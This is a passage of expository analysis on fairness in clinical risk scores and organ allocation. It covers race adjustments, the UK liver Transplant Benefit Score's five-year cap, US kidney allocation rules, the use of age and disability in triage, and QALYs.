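Removing race can also reduce care for the patients it is meant to help. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults from the southern United States, 69 per cent of them Black. Black participants were less likely than white ones to report a family history of the disease (5.9 per cent against 8.4) and more likely to say they didn't know. Yet they were slightly more likely to develop the cancer within ten years (1.5 per cent against 1.3).

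Among white participants, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74. Among Black participants it made almost no difference (0.98). A model without race applied one figure to everyone, so it lowered its predictions equally in both groups when no family history was reported. As a result, it underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. With race included, Black participants made up 74.4 per cent of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1 per cent. If a clinic screened only that half, removing race would mean fewer tests for Black patients.

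Zink and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of family history largely to poorer records, but missing reports can't explain all of it. If Black participants really had as much family history as white participants, and it raised their risk by the same amount, missing reports would reduce the multiplier only from 1.74 to about 1.71. Some people may also have reported the wrong cancer, or other causes may matter more among Black participants. The model with race matched the observed cancer rates better, but it ranked Black participants only slightly better, putting 61.1 per cent of pairs in the right order instead of 60.8.

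Manski (2021), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, makes a more general case for using race. As in the invented clinic, treating a patient with risk r is worth r − t on average, where t is the risk at which treatment breaks even. Suppose t is 7.5 per cent, and two equally large groups of patients differ only in race and risk, with a 6 per cent risk in one group and 12 per cent in the other. A doctor who ignores race sees an average risk of 9 per cent and treats everyone, for an average gain of 1.5 percentage points. A doctor who uses race treats only the higher-risk group, who gain 4.5 points each, so the average gain across all patients is 2.25 points.

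Extra information can't worsen the best result a doctor can achieve, because the doctor can always ignore it. This holds only if the risk estimates are accurate, the doctor acts in each patient's interest, and treating one patient doesn't affect another.

Manski concludes that race-free assessment would harm patients of all races. The mathematics supports the weaker claim that no group would benefit and some might lose. In the example, the higher-risk patients lose nothing when the doctor ignores race, because they get treated either way.

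Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, add an earlier stage in which social disadvantage makes some groups sicker. They argue that society should use prevention to reduce this disadvantage, but that a doctor treating a patient today should still use all information that predicts illness. They also point out that one side of the debate often wants the best outcome for each patient, while the other wants smaller gaps between racial groups.

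### Why few decisions change

Including race in a risk score may hardly improve care, even if it makes the predictions more accurate. It changes almost everyone's estimated risk, but it changes a decision only when the estimates with and without race fall on opposite sides of the threshold for treatment. This mostly happens to patients near the threshold, who have the least to gain or lose from treatment.

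Suppose doctors recommend a statin when a patient's estimated risk of heart disease is at least 7.5 per cent, and we measure the drug's value to a patient as true risk minus that threshold. If a model without race estimates a patient's risk at 7 per cent when it is really 9 per cent, the patient misses a statin worth only 1.5 points. A patient with a true risk of 25 per cent would lose 17.5 points by going untreated, but would still be recommended the drug if the model estimated the risk at 20 per cent.

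Coots and colleagues measured this effect for three diseases. In the table, a gain of 1 equals the benefit of treating or screening one person who has, or would get, the disease.

| Decision | Threshold | Same advice with or without race | Gain from the model without race, per 10,000 people | Extra gain from adding race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statin for heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
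| Drug to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scan for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

For heart disease, the extra gain of 2 per 10,000 comes from the roughly 200 people in every 10,000 whose advice changes. They gain about one percentage point each on average, so most of them must be close to the threshold.

These averages can hide larger effects on one group. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) found that Asian patients whose diabetes risk was estimated at 1 per cent by a model without race had a true risk of about 2 per cent. The screening threshold was 1.5 per cent, so the model would wrongly leave them unscreened. If screening costs $100, including the patient's time, adding race to the model was worth about $1.50 per person overall, but nearly $8 per Asian person and only a few cents per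 Black or Hispanic person.

The 2025 analysis also assumed that the models with race were accurate, which would not hold if the records contained label bias.

### When the reasoning fails

The argument that few people lose much assumes that the treatment threshold is set where benefits equal drawbacks. A shortage can push the threshold far above that point. Coots and colleagues imagined a case in which only people with a heart disease risk above 12 per cent, the riskiest quarter, could have statins. A Black patient with a true risk of 13 per cent but an estimated risk of 11 per cent would then miss a drug worth 5.5 points. In this case, the gain from using race would be about 80 per 10,000 Black patients. With no shortage, the gain was at most 17 per 10,000 for any racial group and any of the three diseases.

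A shortage also violates Manski's condition that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's. Using race can still direct the drug to the people who gain most, but some lower-risk patients from other groups will no longer get it. The same is true of organ transplants.

Removing race from a risk score can cause serious losses when risks differ greatly, even if treatment is plentiful. A score without race might estimate 11 per cent for two patients whose true risks are 2 and 20 per cent. At the statin threshold, the first patient would take a drug that does more harm than good. If side effects set the threshold at 12 per cent, the second would miss a drug that would help, because their true risk is 8 percentage points above the threshold.

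Lung function tests show another way the argument can fail. A patient near the threshold for a statin has little reason to care which side the estimate falls on. But for a veteran, moving up one disability category can be worth $1,991 a year or more, and an applicant just below the fire service's cutoff loses the chance of the job. In these cases a small change in the estimate can have a large effect on someone's life, even if the old and new equations predict illness equally well.

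### Crude categories, stigma and trust

As in the kidney dispute, critics argue that race is too crude a category to guide treatment. Vyas and colleagues note that people differ genetically more within racial groups than between them, and that many health differences probably reflect the effects of racism. They also warn that doctors may see an adjusted result as biological fact instead of an injustice to correct.

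Manski replies that a predictor can be useful without being biological. Doctors ask whether a patient's mother had breast cancer, for example, although the answer reflects shared environment as well as shared genes. This is a good reply to the claim that only biological categories belong in a risk score. But the cause of a correlation still matters in practice, because a correlation found in one group of patients may not hold in another, as happened with the kidney stone score.

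A model without race also generalises, since it gives the same risk to everyone whose other characteristics match. The best solution is to measure whatever race is standing in for. Manski and Mullahy told The EDU Ledger (*A new paper defends the use of race in medicine*) that doctors could stop using race once they had better measures of people's genes and surroundings. Until then, removing race may take information out of the model without replacing it.

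The article also quotes two critics, Jones and Cerdeña, who object that using race in medicine encourages people to treat it as a real biological division. This harm would extend beyond the patients in any study, so a comparison of treatment decisions can't measure it. Manski accepted that fear of misuse is understandable, given the history of racism in medicine, but knew of no research showing how many Americans object to the use of race in risk scores.

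Even a slight loss of trust could outweigh the small gains in accuracy. In the diabetes analysis, a person with a 6 per cent risk would lose about $320 in expected benefit by avoiding a test. If the question about race led one such person for every 210 people assessed to avoid the test, the loss would cancel the average gain of $1.50. Nobody has shown that the question has an effect this large. Coots and colleagues also say that the benefits of using race in diabetes screening may not justify it if it damages trust.

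Trust is a weaker reason to remove race when removing it would mean less care for the patients concerned. A Black patient might dislike the race question in a colorectal cancer score but object more strongly to missing a test because a score without race underestimated their risk. Doctors could explain this tradeoff and ask patients what they prefer.

### When removal was cheap or costly

Removing race did little harm when the benefits and risks of the decision were closely balanced for the patients it affected and treatment was available to anyone who would benefit. Statins fit this description well, as does diabetes screening for most groups. The birth calculator is a less certain case, but its estimate informs a choice the woman can make herself. If a direct measurement can replace race, as cystatin C largely can for kidney function, race can be removed with very little loss of accuracy.

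Removing race harmed some people when a fixed cutoff determined who received something valuable, such as a disability payment, a job or a place in a queue. Some people gained a great deal from the new lung equations and others lost as much, so the average effect is a poor guide to whether the change was fair. Removing race can also do harm when the remaining inputs are less reliable for one group, as with family history of colorectal cancer. A developer can find these harms before removing race by running both versions of a score on the same patients, counting the decisions that change in each group and estimating how much each change would help or harm the patient.

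## Should age count in deciding who is treated?

Removing age from the heart disease equations would change many decisions about statins, whereas removing race changed few. The race-free equations for heart disease and kidney function still use age. In the 2021 kidney equation, a 75-year-old gets an estimate 27 per cent lower than a 25-year-old of the same sex with the same creatinine, while the old race multiplier changed the estimate by only 16 per cent.

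Age is such a strong predictor partly because it reflects health differences missing from the records. Eidelson (2013), in *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act*, reports that a US health official defended the use of age in kidney allocation because the national transplant records left out conditions such as heart disease. A transplant system could rely less on age if it measured the health of patients' hearts and arteries, just as a laboratory that measures cystatin C has little need to consider race when estimating kidney function. Until then, a model that leaves out age will tend to overestimate how long older patients will live and underestimate how long younger ones will.

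An accurate prediction doesn't settle who should get an organ, though. The UK's liver allocation system and the US kidney allocation system both use age to predict survival, and their designers wanted more years of life from scarce organs. Yet the UK system has favoured older patients and the US system younger ones.

### How the UK scores liver patients

Until March 2018, UK transplant centres received livers from their own regions and gave priority to the patients in greatest need. The country then began offering most livers from donors after brain death to named patients on a national list. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the change was intended to gain more years of life from the donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

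When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable patient from 28 characteristics of the patient and the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. If T¹ is the number of days the patient would live with this liver, T⁰ the number without a transplant, and E the average the model expects, then

score = E[min(T¹, 1,826)] − E[min(T⁰, 1,826)].

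The model counts survival only up to 1,826 days, or five years. A patient expected to live 400 of those days without a transplant and 1,600 with one scores 1,200.

This cap leaves out most of what many patients gain. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025*, 83 per cent of adults who have a planned first transplant are alive five years later. A recipient who lives another 40 years counts the same in the score as one who dies just after the fifth anniversary.

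Researchers in Edinburgh tested what this meant for patients of different ages. They took the records of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease severe enough for the waiting list, added realistic invented data where the score needed it, and calculated how each person would rank. The table gives the median for each age group.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UK scale) | 56 | 56 |
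| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the UK, American and European measures of liver disease, but the older group's median score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of that gap came from predicted survival without a transplant, which differed by 598 days. Predicted survival with a transplant differed by only 26 days, because the cap puts nearly everyone close to the maximum.

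Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer when their disease was too mild to qualify for the list. Many younger patients needed a severity above 60, which counts as highly urgent, to reach such a score. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. The Edinburgh results suggest that this is a slight overstatement.

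### What a longer horizon would do

Two hypothetical patients show how much the five years matter. Suppose a 65-year-old would live nine months on average without a new liver and 15 years with one, while a 35-year-old would live three years without one and 30 years with one. To keep the calculation simple, assume each patient's risk of death stays the same from year to year.

| Years counted | Gain for the 65-year-old | Gain for the 35-year-old |
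|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 years | 0.1 years |
| 5 | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 6.5 years | 5.6 years |
| 15 | 8.7 years | 8.8 years |
| Whole life | 14.3 years | 27 years |

With a five-year horizon, the older patient gets the liver, even though the younger patient would gain almost twice as much from it over a whole life. Extending the horizon to ten years would not reverse the ranking in this example, so a modest extension might leave many younger patients ranked where they are now.

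A longer horizon would also mean relying on older data. Doctors can check a five-year prediction against patients who had transplants five years ago, but a 30-year prediction relies on patients treated with the surgery and drugs of 30 years ago. The designers chose five years because they had the data for it. But the target variable was wrong, as it was in the American model that predicted cost instead of illness. The liver scheme was meant to maximise years of life but counted only the first five.

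### The warning and the defence

In 2015, before the scheme began, a patient group warned in its official feedback that the cap would understate what younger people gain. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote this feedback in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The group added that young adults had "not yet had the chance to live their lives" and that long waits damaged their careers and families. The designers kept the cap in 2018 and again when they revised the score in 2022.

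The main evidence for the scheme is that fewer people died waiting. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, simulated three ways of ranking the same patients: by survival on the list, by survival after a transplant, and by the difference between the two. They judged each by deaths on the list and years of life, and chose to rank by the difference. Deaths on the list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, with no loss of survival after transplants. Deaths on the list also became more equal across ages, which supports the scheme because it means older patients had previously been more likely to die waiting.

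Later figures are less impressive. In the three years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adult patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. The pandemic complicates the comparison because it suspended the scheme for over three months in 2020.

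Narayanan and his co-authors doubt that predicting benefit explains any of the improvement. They say the score mostly measures clinical need, because the cap makes survival after a transplant look much the same for everyone. The score may just measure need better than the old formula. National sharing, which began at the same time, may also have helped by sending livers to regions with sicker patients. A comparison of deaths before and after 2018 can't separate these explanations.

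The scheme's estimates of need have also been wrong. The first version predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the list than an otherwise identical patient without cancer, and for about three years cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. The designers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, so the error was hard to see in either model. The estimates could be wrong about age for a similar reason. Patients leave the waiting list when they get a transplant, so if doctors in the past chose their sickest young patients first, the records would make the remaining young patients look safer than young patients in general. The Edinburgh team warned that such biases might make the predictions inaccurate.

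### Three possible repairs

Narayanan and colleagues consider collecting better data, constraining the ages of the people who receive livers, and dropping age from the inputs. They dislike the last option because removing a sensitive input usually leaves the bias in place and can make it worse. The Edinburgh figures show another drawback of dropping age. If the two age groups were the same size and the medians equalled the averages, a model without age would predict that both groups survive about 562 days without a transplant. If the original predictions were right, the older patients would live only half that long, and more of them would die waiting.

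The second repair is a fairness constraint, and the earlier clinic examples showed how much these can reduce total benefit when groups differ in need. A constraint that sent more livers to younger patients would lower the total benefit measured by the score, but the real loss might be smaller, because the score leaves out most of what those patients gain. Correcting the target first would still be better, since a quota would move livers between age groups without improving the ranking within them.

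In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups asked for the scheme to give more weight to years of life gained beyond the first five, now that longer records exist, and to count quality of life on the waiting list. One patient, who was 39 at transplant, had waited more than three years and been too ill to work. Another, who was 27, described having planned suicide. A score that measures only the risk of death would miss this kind of need at any age, but the omission matters most for people who survive the longest while ill.

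### The review of 2025

The British Liver Trust, a charity, said the purpose of the official review was to decide whether to keep or change the scheme. The committee showed patients its draft recommendations in September 2025. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the committee proposed that a revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a public tool for calculating scores, a way to appeal, and a score that measures need, including quality of life if possible.

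These proposals respond to what happened to patients such as Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old whose case the Financial Times reported in 2023. Meredith learned of the score by accident, and officials repeatedly told her she would not understand it. She found out how age affected the score by entering figures into a surgeon's web calculator. Her doctors could not override the result.

PSC Support, which represents people with a bile duct disease often diagnosed before the age of 40, welcomed the advice on age. But if older patients really do die sooner than younger ones with equally damaged livers, then under a need score without age they will again die more often on the list, unless the score measures whatever makes them frailer. The advice is sound if "unadjusted" means that age must not add points of its own once the score accounts for frailty and other illness. The advice also moves the scheme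 further from its original aim of maximising benefit.

In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead putting its recommendations into practice. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that a new score had come into use. PSC Support had already complained that some changes agreed under the existing scheme had still not been made after more than five years.

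In the meantime, hospitals still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. PSC Support calls these organs a lifeline for some of its members, and it wants hospitals to keep choosing the recipients until a new scheme has proved fair.

### Kidneys in the United States

The US had a similar argument over kidneys a decade earlier, with a different result. Its rules ranked adults mainly by how long they had waited. Many young recipients therefore outlived their new kidneys and needed another transplant, while some old recipients died with kidneys that could have worked for years more.

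OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) describes how the US transplant network spent nine years developing a replacement system and ran more than 50 simulations. The network's kidney committee began with "life years from transplant", which is a patient's expected lifetime with a particular kidney minus their expected lifetime without one. Unlike the UK score, this measure had no five-year cap. Transplant centres objected that a patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so they would not know whom to prepare for surgery.

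The committee then considered giving priority to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. It dropped the idea after a warning that the plan could violate age discrimination law. Officials thought the 15-year limit was arbitrary, since a candidate 16 years from the donor's age differs little clinically from one 14 years away. Another plan, which sorted both patients and kidneys into five bands, produced very unequal waiting times.

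The network adopted a narrower rule, which took effect in December 2014. It gives the 20% of adult candidates with the longest predicted survival after a transplant priority for the best 20% of kidneys. The prediction uses age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. Waiting time still largely decides who gets the other kidneys, although some patients, such as those who are hard to match, get extra priority.

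Eidelson points out that this doesn't really answer the charge of arbitrariness. Some candidates still narrowly miss the top fifth because they are a year too old, though they are clinically much like those who narrowly make it. Combining age with other medical facts makes the prediction more accurate, but the added accuracy doesn't justify the part that age plays in it.

### How much matching gains, and who pays

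The 2012 proposal used a simulation to estimate that all the changes together would add 8,380 years of life annually, or about 33 days for each of the 92,696 people then waiting. Part of the gain would come from redirecting kidneys away from patients who would lose little. In a simple case, one kidney will work for 20 years and another for eight. A young patient could use either for its full life, and an older patient will live for eight more years. The two patients get 16 years of use in total if the older patient receives the longer-lasting kidney, but 28 if the young patient does, and the older patient loses nothing.

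Now suppose the older patient could live for another 18 years. Giving that person the better kidney produces 26 years of use in total. Swapping the kidneys raises the total to 28, but the older patient loses ten years. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross objected to an earlier version of the plan for this reason, telling Newsday that many people in their 50s and 60s could live 20 years or more with a good kidney, and that making such kidneys harder for them to get was age discrimination. Ross has argued elsewhere that candidates are owed an equal chance of a kidney, though not a kidney that lasts equally long.

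Later evidence shows that older candidates still benefit greatly from a kidney transplant. In *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years*, Stedman, Ahearn and colleagues (2025) estimate that a transplant adds about five years of life on average for candidates over 55. That gain shrank by less than a year between 1995 and 2020, partly because more people had gained access to transplants. This evidence counts against any suggestion that kidneys are wasted on older people, but it doesn't test the 2014 rule, since many other things changed over those 25 years.

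The rule may be replaced. OPTN's *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) describes work on a system that would combine weighted factors into one score for each candidate. OPTN would then have to set a numerical weight for predicted survival.

### Why the same aim favoured different ages

Dialysis can keep a kidney patient alive for years, and no machine does the same for a failing liver. This medical difference is not the main reason the two systems favour different ages, as data on kidneys alone can show. The table uses projections for US patients who joined the kidney waiting list between 1991 and 1997. The last column is a rough calculation of how a five-year cap would change those projections, again assuming that each patient's yearly risk of death is constant.

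| Age | Expected years without a transplant | Expected years with one | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 14 | 31 | 17 years | 150 days |
| 40–59 | 11 | 22 | 11 years | 165 days |
| 60–74 | 6 | 10 | 4 years | 200 days |

Over a lifetime, the youngest group gains more than four times as much as the oldest. Within five years, the oldest group gains the most, because most younger patients would survive that long on dialysis. The two columns differ only in the time horizon. The true figures would differ, since surgery carries an early risk and dialysis has improved, but "maximise benefit" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the number of years over which to measure it.

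Neither system measures capacity to benefit, which is survival with a transplant minus survival without one. The liver score includes both, but its cap reduces the differences between candidates in survival with a transplant, so the score mostly reflects need. The kidney rule uses only survival with a transplant and ignores how long a candidate would live on dialysis. A measure of need will usually favour older patients, while a measure of survival after transplant will usually favour younger ones, so a designer who picks either for convenience is also choosing which age group to favour.

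### Fair innings

A lifetime horizon counts only the years to come, so choosing one would still leave open the moral question of whether the years a patient has already lived should matter. Suppose a 30-year-old with a second serious illness and an otherwise healthy 60-year-old would each gain ten years from a liver transplant. Anyone who wants only to maximize the years of life gained should be indifferent between them, but many people would choose the 30-year-old, who has lived half as long.

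The philosopher John Harris discussed this intuition in *The Value of Life* (1985) as the "fair innings" argument, a term from cricket. On this view, everyone is entitled to a reasonable span of life, perhaps 70 years. A person who dies sooner has been denied part of that span, while anyone who has lived longer has had a fair share and should give way when there is not enough treatment for both. Everyone below the threshold has an equal claim, so this version would do little for young liver patients, because a 35-year-old would get no priority over a 65-year-old.

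In 1997 the health economist Alan Williams proposed a graduated version, in which a benefit would count for more the further a person was likely to fall short of a normal lifetime of good health. This amounts to a value weight, a number for how much a benefit to one patient counts relative to the same benefit to another. In the liver example above, the older patient gained 3.5 years within the cap and the younger one 2.2, so a year for the 35-year-old would have to count about 1.6 times as much as a year for the 65-year-old to make their claims equal.

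People can see a weight like this and argue about it, but its effect depends on the system that uses it. Over a whole life, the younger patient already gains 27 years against 14.3, and multiplying by 1.6 would raise the ratio from about two to about three. Someone who believes in fair innings might accept that, but someone who wanted only to correct the five-year cap would be counting youth twice, because lifetime totals already include the years beyond the cap.

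Harris also gave the argument against counting age. A person of 75 who wants to go on living would lose everything by dying, just as a person of 25 would, and neither knows how much time is left. On this view, a shorter future is no smaller a loss to the person who has it. The view is appealing as a statement of equal respect, but it is hard to hold consistently. It would imply that a patient who stands to gain a month from treatment has as strong a claim to it as one who stands to gain 30 years, and few doctors would give a scarce liver to a patient who was certain to die within weeks.

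A more practical difficulty is that a fair innings depends on more than age. Women live longer than men on average, and rich people live longer than poor people, so the graduated version would give some priority to men over women of the same age, and to poor people over rich ones. Some supporters would welcome the priority for poor people. A hospital that applied the argument only to age would need a reason to ignore these other differences. It could say that age is easy to verify and that everyone ages, but it would then be conceding that its rule only roughly follows the fair innings principle.

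### Planning a whole life

Norman Daniels defended some age limits in another way in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988). He argued that a rule that puts older patients behind younger ones treats everybody alike over a lifetime, since each person is first young and then old, whereas a rule that always puts one race behind another makes some people worse off for life. Daniels asks what rule people would choose if they had to spread a fair share of health care over their own lives without knowing their present age. They might well give up some treatment in extreme old age for a better chance of reaching it.

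Such a planner would probably not choose the UK's liver score. Priority at 65 does not help someone who dies on the waiting list at 35, and in the earlier example a liver at 35 could bring almost twice as many years. A planner might still accept some extra priority for older patients if they faced death much sooner, but would want to know how many years of life would be lost as a result.

The argument works only if people live under the same rule for most of their lives, as Daniels recognised. A patient who was 55 in 2018 may have waited behind older people under the present score. If the UK reversed the priority in 2030, the same patient, by then 67, would wait behind younger people. Today's older kidney patients in the US likewise spent their youth under a system that didn't give young people the advantage they have now for the best kidneys. A gradual change would spread this unfairness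 but not remove it.

Dennis McKerlie objected that fairness over whole lives is not enough. If a society left all its old people in misery because they had already enjoyed their turn at being young, everybody's lifetime total would be equal, but most people would still think the old were being treated badly. This is a strong objection to using lifetime fairness to decide who gets pain relief or basic care, where a hospital can usually help both patients. It is weaker against a rule for allocating livers, because somebody must go without under any rule.

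### What an age rule expresses

Eidelson raises a concern that neither argument answers, which is that a rule can have fair results and still imply that older people matter less. In two analyses in 2002, the US Environmental Protection Agency valued saving the life of a person over 70 at about two-fifths less than the standard figure. Protesters came to a meeting wearing price tags that read "Seniors on Sale, 37% Off". The agency was valuing the years its rules would save, but the protesters took it to be valuing people, and Eidelson thinks the distinction is very thin.

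Including age in a wider medical prediction, as the US kidney rule does, may cause less offence than an age limit, but it also makes the role of age harder to see. Patients and even liver doctors did not know how strongly age affected the UK score, for example, so for years few people outside the scheme could challenge it.

Priority for children is much less controversial. The US gives them priority for roughly the best third of donated kidneys. In December 2026 the UK made a similar change for hearts, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Urgently ill children had waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults, partly because the old rules put them behind adults for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over. Children will now often come first for an adult heart of the right size, and NHS Blood and Transplant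 expects child heart transplants to rise by a third. Unless more hearts become available, some adults will wait longer. Most of the arguments support giving children priority here, since they had the longer waits, have had the fewest years, and could gain the most if the transplant succeeds.

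## Should disability count in deciding who is treated?

Daniels could defend an age limit because everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old. That defence fails for most disabilities. A rule that put people with cerebral palsy behind other patients would keep them there for their whole lives. Whether a disability should count depends on how it enters the decision, which can happen in four main ways.

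Disability can raise clinical need. In *COVID-19 Mortality Risk in Down Syndrome* (2020), Clift, Coupland and colleagues found that adults with Down syndrome in England were about ten times as likely to die of COVID-19 as otherwise similar adults. A model that ignored Down syndrome would have given them too little protection.

Disability can lower a patient's capacity to benefit from treatment. For example, muscular dystrophy can weaken the breathing muscles, so a patient may struggle to come off a ventilator after major surgery.

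Disability can lower a patient's quality-of-life score. If a cancer drug gives a blind patient and a sighted patient the same number of extra years, an assessor may still count the blind patient's years as worth less.

Disability can also distort a measurement. Paralysed people often lose muscle and so produce less creatinine, which makes their kidneys look healthier than they are.

A model should use greater need and smaller benefit when they are true of the particular patient, because they are medical facts. Distorted measurements should be corrected. A quality-of-life score is partly a moral judgement, so better data alone can't settle whether to use it.

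### A coma scale in pandemic triage

In spring 2020, hospitals feared running out of ventilators, and many US states had plans for choosing who would get one. Many of these plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points each for problems with the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. A higher total suggests a higher risk of death. The points for the brain come from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how well a patient opens their eyes (up to 4), speaks (up to 5) and moves (up to 6). A fully alert patient scores 15 on the coma scale and so gets no SOFA points for the brain.

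Suppose two patients arrive with equally severe COVID-19, and each gets 4 SOFA points for the lungs and 1 for the kidneys. One has cerebral palsy and has never spoken. She is awake and moves her hand when asked, but she gets only 1 out of 5 for speech on the coma scale. Her coma score is therefore 11, which adds 2 SOFA points and brings her total to 7. If the plan offers ventilators first to patients with 5 points or fewer, she will wait behind the other patient, although her brain is working as well as it did before she fell ill.

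A doctor could subtract the points she would have even when well, which would bring her total back to 5. But if she later fell into a deep coma, she would get 4 points for the brain, and subtracting 2 would understate the danger. Judging her by her eyes and movements alone would be safer. Either way, somebody has to find out what she could do before the illness. Software that copies the coma score from her hospital record would repeat the error unless somebody had also entered that information.

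SOFA also predicted death poorly in patients without disabilities. Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) tested it on 675 people with COVID-19 pneumonia who needed ventilators. When one patient who died was compared with one who survived, SOFA rated the patient who died as being at higher risk only 59 per cent of the time, while age alone did so 66 per cent of the time.

### How officials changed the plans

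The civil rights office of the US health department (HHS) warned in March 2020 that discrimination law still applied in an emergency. Alabama's plan had listed people with severe intellectual disabilities as people who might be poor candidates for a ventilator. The office closed its Alabama case in April, after the state removed its discriminatory guidelines. Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah revised their plans later in 2020, followed by North Carolina and a group in North Texas in January 2021 and Arizona that May.

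The office recommends allowing doctors to consider whether a patient is likely to die in hospital or soon after leaving. It rejects judgements about quality of life or long-term life expectancy, as well as blanket exclusions of people with a given disability. It also says that scoring systems may need "reasonable modifications" to be accurate for disabled patients, and that hospitals should not reassign a ventilator that a patient depends on and brings from home.

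Under another of these practices, hospitals should not give patients lower priority because their disability means they would need more treatment. Suppose one patient needs a ventilator for 20 days and two others need it for ten days each, one after the other. A hospital that ignores duration may save the first patient and lose the other two. The rule protects disabled people who recover slowly, but its supporters have to accept that it may sometimes save fewer people.

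England had a similar dispute. On 20 March 2020 NICE, which issues guidance to the health service, told hospitals to assess adults with the nine-point Clinical Frailty Scale, which depends largely on how much help a person needs in daily life. Doctors were to consider whether intensive care was appropriate for patients scoring 5 or more. Someone who needs help with bathing scores about 6, and someone who depends on others for all personal care scores about 7.

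In an 80-year-old who managed alone until last year, needing that much help is a sign of failing health. A healthy 25-year-old with a learning disability may have needed the same help since childhood, so her need for it is poor evidence about whether she would survive pneumonia. After objections from disabled people, families and charities, NICE changed the guidance on 25 March, telling doctors not to use the scale for younger people or for anyone with a learning disability, autism or a stable long-term disability such as cerebral palsy.

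Surgical risk scores could contain the same mistake. Users of the American College of Surgeons' calculator enter whether a patient is independent, partially dependent or totally dependent. If most of the dependent patients in its data were frail and old, it may overstate the danger of an operation for a young person who has always needed help with dressing. To check, researchers would have to compare its predictions with actual outcomes for patients whose dependence was lifelong and stable.

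### The same ten years, counted as ten or six

Health economists often compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they produce. A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a score for its quality, from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health). Suppose a treatment saves two patients, who each live another ten years. One returns to full health and gains 10 × 1 = 10 QALYs. The other has a permanent impairment scored at 0.6 and gains 10 × 0.6 = 6. A health system willing to pay $50,000 per QALY would spend up to $500,000 to save the first and $300,000 to save the second.

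Agencies such as NICE usually apply QALYs to treatments rather than individual patients, so the discount for disability mainly affects drugs that extend life with a disabling disease. An AI system that ranked patients by expected QALYs would apply the same discount directly to each person.

Defenders of QALYs argue that they measure how much health a treatment produces, and that a QALY counts the same whoever receives it. Scoring quality also lets a health system value treatments that don't extend life. Curing the second patient's impairment for ten years would be worth 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 QALYs, but a system that counted only years of life would give the cure no value.

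Critics object that this method values some people's lives less than others. Harris, who also argued against counting age, called this double jeopardy, since a person already disadvantaged by an impairment then gets lower priority for rescue because of it. The objection is strong when the treatment saves lives and the impairment has no effect on whether it works. It is much weaker when a health system is choosing between two drugs for the same patients, who have every reason to prefer the drug that leaves them healthier.

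The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US organisation that assesses the value of drugs, reports "equal value of life years gained" alongside QALYs. This measure gives every added year the same score, about 0.85, the average for the US population, so both patients gain 8.5. A 2024 US federal rule restricts measures that discount the value of extending life because of a disability.

The equal-value measure still counts improvements in quality during years that patients would have lived anyway, but it ignores quality during the added years. Suppose two drugs each give the same patients ten more years, the first at a quality of 0.6 and the second at 0.8. The first drug gains 6 QALYs and the second gains 8, but both score 8.5 on the equal-value measure. An agency that relied on that measure alone would see no reason to pay more for the second drug, even though it gives patients a better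 quality of life.

### Can a system value both rescue and cure?

John, Millum and Wasserman (2017) discuss the QALY trap in *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*. If removing an impairment adds something of value, then saving someone without it seems to be worth more than saving someone with it. To hold that saving either person is worth exactly the same, we seem to have to accept that removing the impairment adds nothing.

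They find problems with the existing solutions and defend a moderate form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. As an invented example of how this could work, suppose the value of a life rises with the logarithm of all the QALYs in it, so that each extra QALY counts for less the more a person has already had. Two patients are 40, and treatment would give each ten more years. One has always been in full health, while the other has had an impairment scored at 0.6 since birth.

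| | QALYs so far | After rescue | Value of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full health | 40 | 50 | ln(50/40) = 0.22 |
| Lifelong impairment | 24 | 30 | ln(30/24) = 0.22 |

The two rescues have equal value because each raises the patient's total by a quarter. A cure still has value, because removing the second patient's impairment for those ten years would bring her total to 34 instead of 30, which adds ln(34/30) = 0.13.

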